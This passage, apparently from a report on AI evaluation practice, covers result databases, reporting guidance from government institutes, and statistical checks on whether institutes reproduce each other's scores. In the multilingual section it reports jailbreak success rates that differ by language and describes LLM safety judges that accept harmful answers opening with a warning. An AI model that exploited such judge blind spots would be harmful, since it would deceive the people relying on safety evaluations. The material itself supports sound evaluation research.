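Inspect's logs contain much more detail about how a test ran. The converter for these logs keeps the available tools, the limits on the run and, if logged, the LLM judge and its instructions. It can also replace a vague model name such as "gpt-4o-mini" with a dated one such as "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" if the log shows which release produced the answers.

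Software checks each submission for required fields and correct data types. It doesn't run the evaluation, so a wrong score in the right format will pass.

When two results conflict, the database keeps both, as it does with the two LLaMA scores, and shows that they came from different harnesses. Each run gets its own identifier, even if its settings look the same as another run's, because the two may differ in something that nobody wrote down. Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it, so contributors fix errors by adding a correction or retraction. One drawback is that users have to work out for themselves which records are duplicates and which are real repeats. That still seems better than merging them automatically, since averaging the two LLaMA scores would give about 56, a result that neither harness produced.

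### What Evaluation Cards add

A database of 200,000 results is hard to read, and a score's label may be misleading. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a layer on top of Every Eval Ever that combines its results with descriptions of the models and benchmarks. They started from a review of 52 papers on how to report evaluations, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

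Their system places every score in a hierarchy with five levels. They give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

1. The family is MATH, a group of related benchmarks.
2. The composite is a collection published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Some benchmarks don't belong to a composite.
3. The benchmark is MATH-500, one particular version.
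4. The split is its advanced mathematics section.
5. The metric is accuracy.

The full path shows that the GPT-5 figure covers one section of one version of MATH. Someone who read only the original claim might think that the model had solved nearly every problem in the benchmark.

The system then adds four signals. The reproducibility signal warns when settings such as the temperature or prompt are missing. The completeness signal measures how many of the recommended fields are filled in. The provenance signal covers whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, along with known risks of the benchmark. The comparability signal warns of differences in setup, or of scores that differ between versions or reporters. Researchers and policy staff see all this in separate displays.

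To compare scores, the system has to match names that may refer to the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Matching them could introduce errors, since "gpt-4-0613" is one dated release and a tester who wrote only "gpt-4" may have used another.

### What the official guidance asks evaluators to do

These formats can store a setting only if the evaluator wrote it down. Three government documents from 2026 ask evaluators to do so, among other things. The International Network published the first in February, after workshops in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas on which the members agreed:

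- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it.
- They should explain their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results.
- They should match the test to its purpose, which may be a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
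- They should describe each evaluation separately in a report.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- They should strengthen validity by reporting uncertainty and designing tests with real use in mind.
- They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

The eight principles help a reader judge a report, but they won't make two scores comparable, because two institutes could follow all eight and still choose different prompts, token limits and scoring code. The members also left open how flexible a report template should be and which details evaluators should share.

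The Network's best-practice document, which followed in July, is much more specific. Evaluators should check that a benchmark suits their purpose, try a small run first, and keep complete logs of both the model and any LLM judge. They should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompts, the settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should repeat tests even with the temperature set to zero, because a provider's servers can still cause answers to vary.

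One of its recommendations could make sharing harder. Evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best from a model are supposed to do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a starting point, the International Network suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final score. With a benchmark of 200 questions, that might leave 50. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error would be

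√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 4.2 percentage points,

compared with 2.1 points for all 200 questions. The rule prevents a flattering score, but a second institute that divides the questions differently will report on a different 50. The Network does ask evaluators to document their splits, and institutes that want comparable scores would have to agree on one in advance.

The document covers existing automated tests. It leaves out red teaming, studies of whether AI helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. Much of the advice applies to agents, but the Network refers evaluators elsewhere for guidance on scaffolds and other agent-specific issues.

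The third document is NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide on which CAISI requested comments in January. It is voluntary, and CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network built on this draft for its own document.

The reporting guidance in the draft of NIST AI 800-2 matters most for reuse. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to share evaluation details, consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the comment asks CAISI to call transcripts a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluations of agents.

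Their argument for repeated runs also shows that an average score can hide whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. The first always fails on the same 30% of tasks, so a company could give those tasks to a person. The second fails on different tasks each time, and the company can't predict which. Only item-level records from several runs can tell the two agents apart. The researchers ran each task five times in their own work.

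Neither the Network nor CAISI can make evaluators follow this advice, and evaluators who ignore it risk little unless customers start asking for the records.

### Benchmarks with a single operator

A common specification is easier to enforce if one body owns the questions and the scoring. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released such a benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. It tests whether chatbots give unsafe responses in twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. Developers can practise on half of the roughly 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. Several models judge the responses, and the chatbot gets one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". All but the top grade depend on how often the chatbot gives unsafe responses compared with a set of reference models.

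If two companies have AILuminate grades from the same version, their systems were given the same test under the same scoring rules, so a buyer can compare the grades without asking whose harness each company used. The buyer does have to accept MLCommons's definition of an unsafe response and its judge models. Hiding prompts reduces the risk of contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the full record of an official test, so they have to trust the operator, which shared records were supposed to make unnecessary.

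NIST has begun something similar with its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that gives developers unseen data to process and applies common metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). It will start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Some records will also have to stay private for security reasons. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. But it would withhold sensitive details, such as test data on cyberattacks or on chemical and biological weapons, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. Governments may care most about these tests, and they could probably share full records only with institutions they already trust.

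### The objection that most records are incomplete

The most serious objection is that few existing results come with the details that would make them reusable. Batzner and colleagues measured how often the fields in their own database had an entry, giving each of the 31 source formats equal weight:

| Field | Share of records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
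| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

A buyer who picks a result at random is likely to find even less detail than these figures suggest. When every result counts equally, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of cases. The main reason is that about 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often omit such details.

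In a study of about 102,000 results, Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of the scores they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a score, the outside testers had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported scores, the scores often diverged.

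Supporters reply that a partial record at least shows what is missing. If Every Eval Ever had accepted only complete records, it would have had to reject nearly all results already published. A buyer who sees two conflicting scores and a blank under "platform" knows that the servers might be the cause and can ask the testers. Without the blank, the buyer might not think to ask. Buyers can also search for the minority of results that include the settings they care about.

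This is a good defence of the database, but it doesn't help with most of the old results. When Batzner and colleagues reran some HELM tests, they found answers that differed from the published ones, but sometimes couldn't tell why because information about the servers was missing. Knowing that a temperature setting is missing doesn't tell anyone what it was, and after two years the tester may not know either.

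For new results, however, a harness such as Inspect already logs most of the required settings during a run, and the converter can put them into the common format. A buyer or regulator could refuse to consider a score submitted without its log. Providing the log would take the tester very little work for an ordinary benchmark with public questions.

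## The case for repeating the tests independently

A buyer with the full record of a test can mark the answers again, but those answers still come from one institution's run, on questions it chose. Some evaluators think institutions should keep running their own tests even when another institution has published a result. Adan and colleagues treat the ability to repeat tests as a condition of independence. They also want evaluators to be free to choose their methods, publish their findings and keep testing as new models come out.

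Supporters of repeating tests independently can argue that repetition finds errors that documents don't show, and that testers who only read other people's results lose the skill to judge them. They can also argue that institutions face different decisions, languages and laws, and that whoever designs a shared test decides what counts as harm.

### One test in ten languages

The best evidence that a result from one setting may not hold in another comes from the International Network's second joint exercise, which followed a 2024 pilot. In early 2025, members tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili,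 Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The English test had 699 prompts in five harm categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, but translated only part of the set into some languages. An LLM judge decided whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the participating institutes then marked the responses, and their mark replaced the LLM's if the two disagreed.

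On average, people found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English score. A buyer who saw only these averages might conclude that an English result was close enough to use for other languages.

The gaps were much larger for some kinds of harm. When Japan's institute ran the jailbreaking prompts itself, the attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. In French, the average gap was only about 1 percentage point, but both models did 8–10 points worse than in English on jailbreaking and 6–8 points better on one set of privacy questions. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8% lower in English than in the best other language,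 and the other scored about 14% lower.

The quality of the LLM judge also varied by language:

| Language | How often the judge and the human marker disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Some of these disagreements don't affect safety. In French, the judge and the human marker agreed 97% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, and disagreed more often about whether it was a refusal. The Japanese errors were more serious. People found 81 of one model's 400 responses to AILuminate prompts unacceptable, and the judge accepted 40 of those. Using the judge alone would have put the share of acceptable responses at 90%, compared with 80% under human marking. The judge never rejected a response that a person had accepted, so all of its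 errors on acceptability made the model look safer. Across the languages, its most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

Some prompts made little sense in another country. One treated T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" as a copyrighted poem, but the Canadian marker pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Translation also caused problems. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request more innocent.

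These problems make it harder to say how much of each gap came from the models. Vij and colleagues also ran the test only once per language, and some languages had only one marker. In Japan, the markers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Both models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current model behaves in Japanese. Still, a gap as large as 63.7% against 26.3% is hard to attribute to chance, and a Japanese buyer could not have predicted it from the English score.

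Institutions may also need different results because they face different decisions. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that should avoid missing good candidates, while a content filter may need to avoid removing harmless posts. A high score on a public benchmark doesn't show that either tool will meet its requirement, because a model can still fail once a company connects it to its own data and tools.

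All this gives an institution good reason to run tests that fit its own circumstances, but less reason to repeat tests that others have already run. For example, a Kenyan bank that writes Kiswahili questions about its refund policy has created a new test, but it still has little reason to run GPQA-Diamond again.

### What a second run can find

Japan's institute found the judge's mistakes in Japanese by reading stored responses from Singapore's run, without running the models again. Anyone who had the records and read Japanese well could have done the same, so this discovery supports sharing records at least as much as it supports repeating tests.

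Some errors only show up when someone runs the model again. The first tester may have used a faulty server or had an unusually good run, and even a complete record of that run might look normal. Japan and Australia repeated tests in Japanese and Mandarin partly to find out whether the computing set-up affected the results. In Japan's run, 63.7% of attacks on one model succeeded, so it resisted only 36.3%. Yet the exercise's overall findings give a rate of about 50% for acceptable responses to jailbreaking in the worst-performing languages, including Japanese. The two figures may reflect different marking methods, so the gap doesn't prove that the runs differed, but it gives the institutes something to investigate that a single run would not have.

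Running the same test again won't reveal a mistake in the test itself, as the earlier example of leaked solutions shows. Suppose each of two testers has a 30% chance of overlooking a fault of this kind. If they build and check their tasks separately, the chance that both overlook a fault of this kind is

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

If the second tester uses the first one's files without checking them, the chance stays at 30%. Repeating a test is therefore most useful as a check when the second tester rebuilds part of it, which also makes the repetition more expensive.

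### Keeping the skill to judge a result

An institution that only accepts other people's results may eventually have no staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. One example is elicitation, which means finding out the most a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators may need to adjust their prompts over several runs to do this, and asks them to document each change and its effect. Someone who had never done this work would struggle to tell whether a dozen documented attempts were thorough or careless.

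Singapore AISI says evaluators need to be able to create realistic test data, find the weaknesses of an LLM judge and connect their tools to unfamiliar systems. People probably learn these skills best through practice. Evaluators also need experts in the relevant field and some knowledge of the law.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about how quickly such skills fade or how much testing it takes to maintain them. Kenya's experience suggests that an institute can learn something by taking part in tests run by others. Kenya marked responses in the multilingual exercise and designed tasks in the next one a few months later, and there is no record that it ran a model itself in between.

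Staying in practice doesn't require repeating a particular result either. An institute could accept CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score for DeepSeek V4 and have its staff run a test that nobody else has tried. The staff would get the same practice, and everyone would learn something new about the model.

### Who decides what counts as harm

In the multilingual exercise, the institutes discussed the harm categories together, but Singapore wrote the guide for marking responses. Canada's Cantonese marker followed the guide and disagreed with some of the results. In one case, a model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, but added a warning. This was acceptable under the guide, which the marker found questionable. In another, neither model gave harmful steps in reply to a prompt about tracing digital art, but both responses counted as unacceptable because they didn't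 mention the ethical problem. An institution that accepts the final score also accepts these two decisions, probably without knowing about them.

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published a study of who gets to make such decisions. They examined the Network's three published joint exercises and recorded what each member institute did in each one. This produced 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. The members divided the work very unevenly, even counting only the exercises in which an institute has a recorded role:

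| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

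Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Only 13 of the 29 records show an institute running models. Seven of the other 16 come from the pilot, whose report names only the three leaders, so those institutes may have done unrecorded work. Institutes that did not lead did most of the translation and marking. In the multilingual exercise, Canada, Kenya, France and Korea marked responses from models that Singapore had run.

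Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili responses in that exercise and wrote the analysis of them. For the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, it built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and led the analysis, using its own marking guides. Of the four institutes that helped design the exercise without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running models. Kenya could add the risks it cared about to the test, but it did not decide how to score them. The published record doesn't show that it had any right to rerun its tasks.

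Lack of money alone doesn't seem to explain this, since Canada is a rich country and also has no record of running models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialise in languages.

The same study covers twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on somebody else's computers never had more than "partial" independence. Only two teams reached "high" independence, and both controlled their computing resources as well as the test design. This finding is weaker than it sounds because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without secure access to computers was bound to score badly.

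Supporters of independent repetition still support joint exercises, but they want each participant to lead at least one harm category or group of tasks, including its scoring, and to have its own access to the models. Participants should also be free to publish separately and reuse the tests they helped build. Supporters would extend this approach to the rules for evaluators, because organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure wrote most of the existing minimum standards, including AEF-1.

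If a joint exercise met these conditions, disagreements about harm would give members much less reason to repeat it. But members would still have to agree on a common definition of harm or publish several scores. An institute that can't get its definition into the shared test will have to run its own test.

### How the American and British institutes divided the work

Two institutes can also divide the testing of one model between them. The US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and its British counterpart did this with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the work a joint evaluation. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes it more exactly as parallel testing, in which the institutes ran "separate but complementary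 tests".

The two institutes' tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and safety, but for biology, only the American institute's results were published. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also describes an LLM judge that the American institute developed for its own tests of the model's safeguards. Each institute kept its own methods and gained evidence from tests that it hadn't paid to run. However, neither could confirm a particular score of the other's by running a different test. If their tests of the same ability had given conflicting results, they would still have known that the conflict needed explaining.

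US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published another joint report that December, on OpenAI's o1. US AISI then played a smaller part in the Network's exercises. It contributed only to the analysis of a cybersecurity test in the second exercise and did not take part in the third.

In December 2025 the Network took its present name and made the UK its coordinator. Its members also committed to a stronger focus on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remains a member and published the Network's areas of consensus in 2026 through NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

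Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025. But pairs of institutes have continued to work together. Singapore and Korea jointly tested AI agents, and the American and British institutes worked together on Kimi K3. The Network as a whole seems to have moved from testing models together to agreeing on how its members should test them.

### What a small institute can afford

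One objection to repeating tests independently is that small institutes can't afford it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) argues that evaluation has become so expensive that cost now affects who can do it. UK AISI says that some tests of the most advanced models require hundreds of millions of tokens, and that evaluators have less time to run tests because developers release new models so quickly.

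France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, has published advice for evaluators in this position. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, they should first work out what decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should then run light tests to see whether anything is worth a closer look, and state the limitations in their report.

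Suppose a Kenyan tax office is considering a chatbot that would answer questions in Kiswahili. A slightly different GPQA-Diamond score wouldn't change its decision, so it can accept the published one. Frequent unacceptable answers in Kiswahili would change the decision. If the developer reports that 90% of the chatbot's English responses are acceptable, the tax office could write 100 Kiswahili prompts and have staff mark the responses. Suppose 80 are acceptable. The 95% margin of error is about

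1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 8 percentage points,

so the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%, and the English figure is unlikely to hold in Kiswahili. A hundred prompts are enough to reveal a problem of this size. To measure a rate near 90% to within 2 points, the office would need about 860 prompts, which it might decide to write only if the first hundred gave it a reason to.

Computing power isn't always the main obstacle, either. One project that Adan and colleagues examined, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used only about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single ordinary graphics card. Its African partners supplied the scans but didn't do the analysis, which Adan and colleagues attribute to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority rather than hardware.

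Light tests work much less well for AI agents. UK AISI has found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. It is informative if an agent breaks into a computer network during a light test, but an agent that fails may only have run out of tokens. The International Network still has not settled whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice. A small institute can reasonably rely on a larger one for expensive agent tests and spend its own money on testing in its own language, which the larger institute is less likely to do.

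## Whether different institutions get the same score

A small institute that relies on a larger one's agent tests assumes that it would have got much the same scores itself. Few studies have tested that assumption directly. The clearest evidence comes from a small exercise in 2024, in which three government institutes gave one model some school mathematics problems and at first got different scores.

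### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, reported the results. Their technical staff met weekly, wrote down their settings, and used two harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot.

The first benchmark was GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 primary-school word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples.

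| Institute | GSM8K, first score (%) | GSM8K, after debugging (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | Unchanged | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | Unchanged | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

At first, the largest gap in scores, 6.5 percentage points, was between the two institutes that used the same examples. Anyone with only a description of the prompts would have expected these two to agree.

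To find the cause, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. After they removed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, with about 83 more answers counted as correct.

Nobody could have worked this out from the published scores, because Singapore's lower score could have meant either that Singapore had made a mistake or that the other two institutes had marked too generously. The institutes settled the matter by reading the transcripts, which contained the model's answers. This supports sharing full records, although the institutes also needed each other's code and several weeks of meetings.

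The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The institutes searched for a fault because their scores differed, and might not have searched if all three had made the same mistake and got 89.9%. Debugging until scores match also makes agreement more likely. Participants in the pilot discussed registering methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would reduce this problem.

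GSM8K is also easy for such a model. The participants acknowledged that it was probably saturated, meaning that good models already answer nearly every question correctly. When two testers both measure a score of around 96%, neither result can be more than about 4 points too low, so a close match on GSM8K is weak evidence of how well institutes would agree on a hard benchmark.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise questions that the passage doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is right with the share of the right answer that the model included. This time, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British and Singaporean institutes both gave basic instructions, but the British one gave no examples and the Singaporean one gave four. The American institute also gave no examples,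 but it wrote more detailed instructions, spent extra time improving them, and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, though neither institute had made a mistake. The British score is probably a better guide to what the model does with a plain prompt, and the American score is probably a better guide to what a careful engineer could get from it. The American institute changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the scores don't show which change mattered more. The Network found it useful to report a range of scores across prompting strategies instead of choosing one.

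A buyer who saw only the scores could not have known that these two disagreements had different causes. At least one institute's set-up for GSM8K needed correcting, while the institutes had measured slightly different things under the name SQuAD2.0.

### How laboratories decide whether two results agree

Two scores rarely match exactly, so laboratories need a rule for how large a gap they can ignore. They usually start by splitting the variation in results into two parts. One is the variance within a laboratory, σ_r², which comes from repeating the test under the same conditions. The other is the variance between laboratories, σ_L². For a single result from any of the laboratories, the total is

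σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r².

If each institute averages *n* runs, only the run-to-run variance shrinks, and the total variance becomes σ_L² + σ_r²/n. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and 3 points between institutes. A single run then has a total standard deviation of √(9 + 25) ≈ 5.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to √(9 + 2.5) ≈ 3.4, but no number of runs can bring it below 3. An institute that repeats its own test many times may therefore get a very stable score that other institutes still can't reproduce.

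Three institutes are too few for a good estimate of σ_L. Still, the standard deviation of the pilot's three GSM8K scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after the debugging. For SQuAD2.0, where the prompts still differed, the standard deviation was 4.7 points.

For a particular pair of results, organisers of proficiency tests often use the normalised error, the measure that the Tunis cybersecurity laboratory also relied on:

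E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, usually twice the standard error. An absolute value above 1 indicates that the two results disagree.

To use this formula on the GSM8K scores, a reader has to know what the plus-or-minus figures mean, which the pilot report doesn't explain. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the British score, this gives

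√(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) ≈ 0.6 percentage points,

and for the American score, it gives 0.5. Both match the published figures, so these are almost certainly single standard errors. The expanded uncertainties are therefore about 1.2 and 1.0, and

E_n = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.0.

The British and American results are therefore right at the limit, even after the joint debugging. A reader who mistook the published figures for 95% margins would get about 2.0 and conclude that the two institutes clearly disagreed.

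Singapore's scores have no published margin, but the same formula gives one. The other comparisons then look like this:

| Results compared | Gap (points) | Absolute E_n |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's first score and the American score | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Singapore's first score and the British score | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| British and American scores | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Singapore's corrected score and the British score | 1.4 | 0.9 |
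| Singapore's corrected score and the American score | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The calculation would have flagged Singapore's first score without anyone seeing a transcript, but it would not have explained the gap or shown which institute was wrong. It also flags differences that nobody needs to fix. For example, E_n for the British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 is 9.4, if the plus-or-minus figures are again single standard errors.

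Two institutes whose results differ only by independent random error will still reach the limit about 5% of the time. With three institutes, and so three pairs to compare, the chance that at least one pair reaches it is about 11%. An E_n of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the British and American set-ups.

E_n can also make poor testing look acceptable. If an institute ran only 100 of the GSM8K questions and reported a score of 93%, the expanded uncertainty would be about 5 points, and the score would "agree" with all the others in the table. A buyer should therefore look at the uncertainties as well as E_n.

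### Comparing answers to the same questions

The calculation so far assumes that each institute drew its own random sample of questions, but both asked the same 1,319. If the set happened to contain unusually hard problems, both scores would fall, and the difference between them would hardly change. Treating the two errors as independent therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty of the difference.

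A paired comparison avoids this by looking at each question separately. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the American run got right, and *c* the number that only the British run got right. Questions that both runs got right, or both got wrong, don't contribute to the difference. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The British run got about 69 questions wrong and the American run about 48. The pilot report doesn't give the number of questions that both runs got wrong. If it was 30, then 39 questions were wrong only in the British run (b = 39) and 18 only in the American run (c = 18), and the standard error of the difference is about 0.57 points instead of the 0.80 used in the earlier calculation. Dividing the 1.6-point gap by twice the new figure gives about 1.4, which is over the limit. If the British run also got all 48 of the American run's questions wrong, the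 result would be 2.3.

Some overlap seems likely, since both institutes tested the same model and it would presumably do poorly on the same problems. The remaining gap may well be real, and the solved examples are one possible cause. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, and their corrected scores differed by only 0.2 points, while the British score was lower than both. But this is one comparison among three institutes, and they may have differed in other ways too.

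Doing the paired calculation properly requires both institutes' results for each question. Published averages aren't enough, even with margins of error.

### Rerunning HELM question by question

Batzner and colleagues had records of this kind when they reproduced results from HELM, the Stanford harness. They reran three older open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks in which the model answers each prompt once, and compared their scores for each question with the official ones.

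Comparing results question by question is a stricter test than comparing averages, because two runs could each get half the questions right and still disagree on every question. Batzner and colleagues counted a pair of scores as matching only if they were equal to within one part in a billion.

Of the 42 model-benchmark combinations, 39 could be compared. The other three involved Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 examples numbered the same way, but none of the examples matched. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the same instructions and random seed had selected different products. A tester who matched the records by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

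The largest disagreement among the 39 was over Pythia's score on a reasoning benchmark. In the official run, each of the model's answers began with a line break, which the software treated as the signal to stop, so the records contained only empty answers and the score was zero. The rerun produced real answers, and a few of them were right. Repeating the official run on the same servers and software would presumably have given zero again, so the official score was reproducible even though it was not valid.

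On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and rerun scores matched 92.2% of the time for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. The benchmark's settings make the model's answers partly random, so some mismatches were inevitable. If a model has a chance *p* of getting a question right on each run, two independent runs will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

because both can be right or both can be wrong. A model that is right only 4% of the time would agree with itself 92% of the time, mostly by being wrong twice. If some questions are easier than others, agreement will be higher still for the same average score. The formula only approximates the WikiFact comparison, because the official records stored one answer per question and the rerun stored five. But it shows why 92% agreement could be either reassuring or nearly meaningless, depending on how often the model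 is right.

Smaller disagreements remained elsewhere, mainly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues think the servers or their software may be responsible, but the evidence doesn't rule out other causes, such as differences in numerical precision.

The reproduction gives good evidence about how well someone can follow a published procedure for simple tests. It doesn't show how often two institutions would agree if each wrote its own prompts and scoring code. It also doesn't cover agents, whose results depend on many more choices. It used only three small models, which are too few to estimate a general rate of agreement for today's systems.

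### Exercises with a common protocol

The cleanest way to measure agreement would be for several institutes to each run the same fixed protocol on the same model several times and publish every score. The Network came close to doing this twice in 2025.

Japan's and Australia's reruns in the multilingual exercise kept Singapore's settings but used slightly different computing set-ups. Vij and colleagues also describe repeat runs to check consistency, three in English and two in Japanese, and call the results "sufficiently consistent". This is encouraging, but they are judging overall results and don't state how far apart those results could be. The gap between the Japanese jailbreaking figures described earlier shows why separate scores with margins of error would be more useful.

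The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, for which the institutes agreed on prompts and a single harness before they began. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations, as they had in the pilot. However, only the British institute ran the models, producing 800 runs of Cybench tasks and 130,000 runs of a French benchmark, which the others helped to analyse. This shared the work efficiently but left no second set of scores to compare.

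The July 2025 exercise on agents came closer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. They started from a common baseline of ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the same tools, and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each institute then changed some of the settings to see the effect.

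The exercise was designed to measure the effect of the settings. The main statistical model has terms for the token limit, tools, prompts, temperature, benchmark and AI model, but none for the institute that ran the test, so it does not estimate σ_L, the variation between institutes. If one institute's servers had consistently produced lower scores, this analysis could have missed the effect or attributed it to a setting the institute had changed.

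Results also varied between attempts within a single institute. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and the other model did the same on 39. With one of the prompts, the standard deviation in the success rate across attempts reached 5.5 points. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Two institutes that each tried every task once could easily get scores several points apart, even if they ran the tests the same way.

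Institutes that use a common protocol can get the same score because they share its errors. The instructions for one Intercode task gave the wrong filename, which caused four of the ten attempts that Seah and colleagues examined to fail. Any institute that used the same instructions would have had the same problem.

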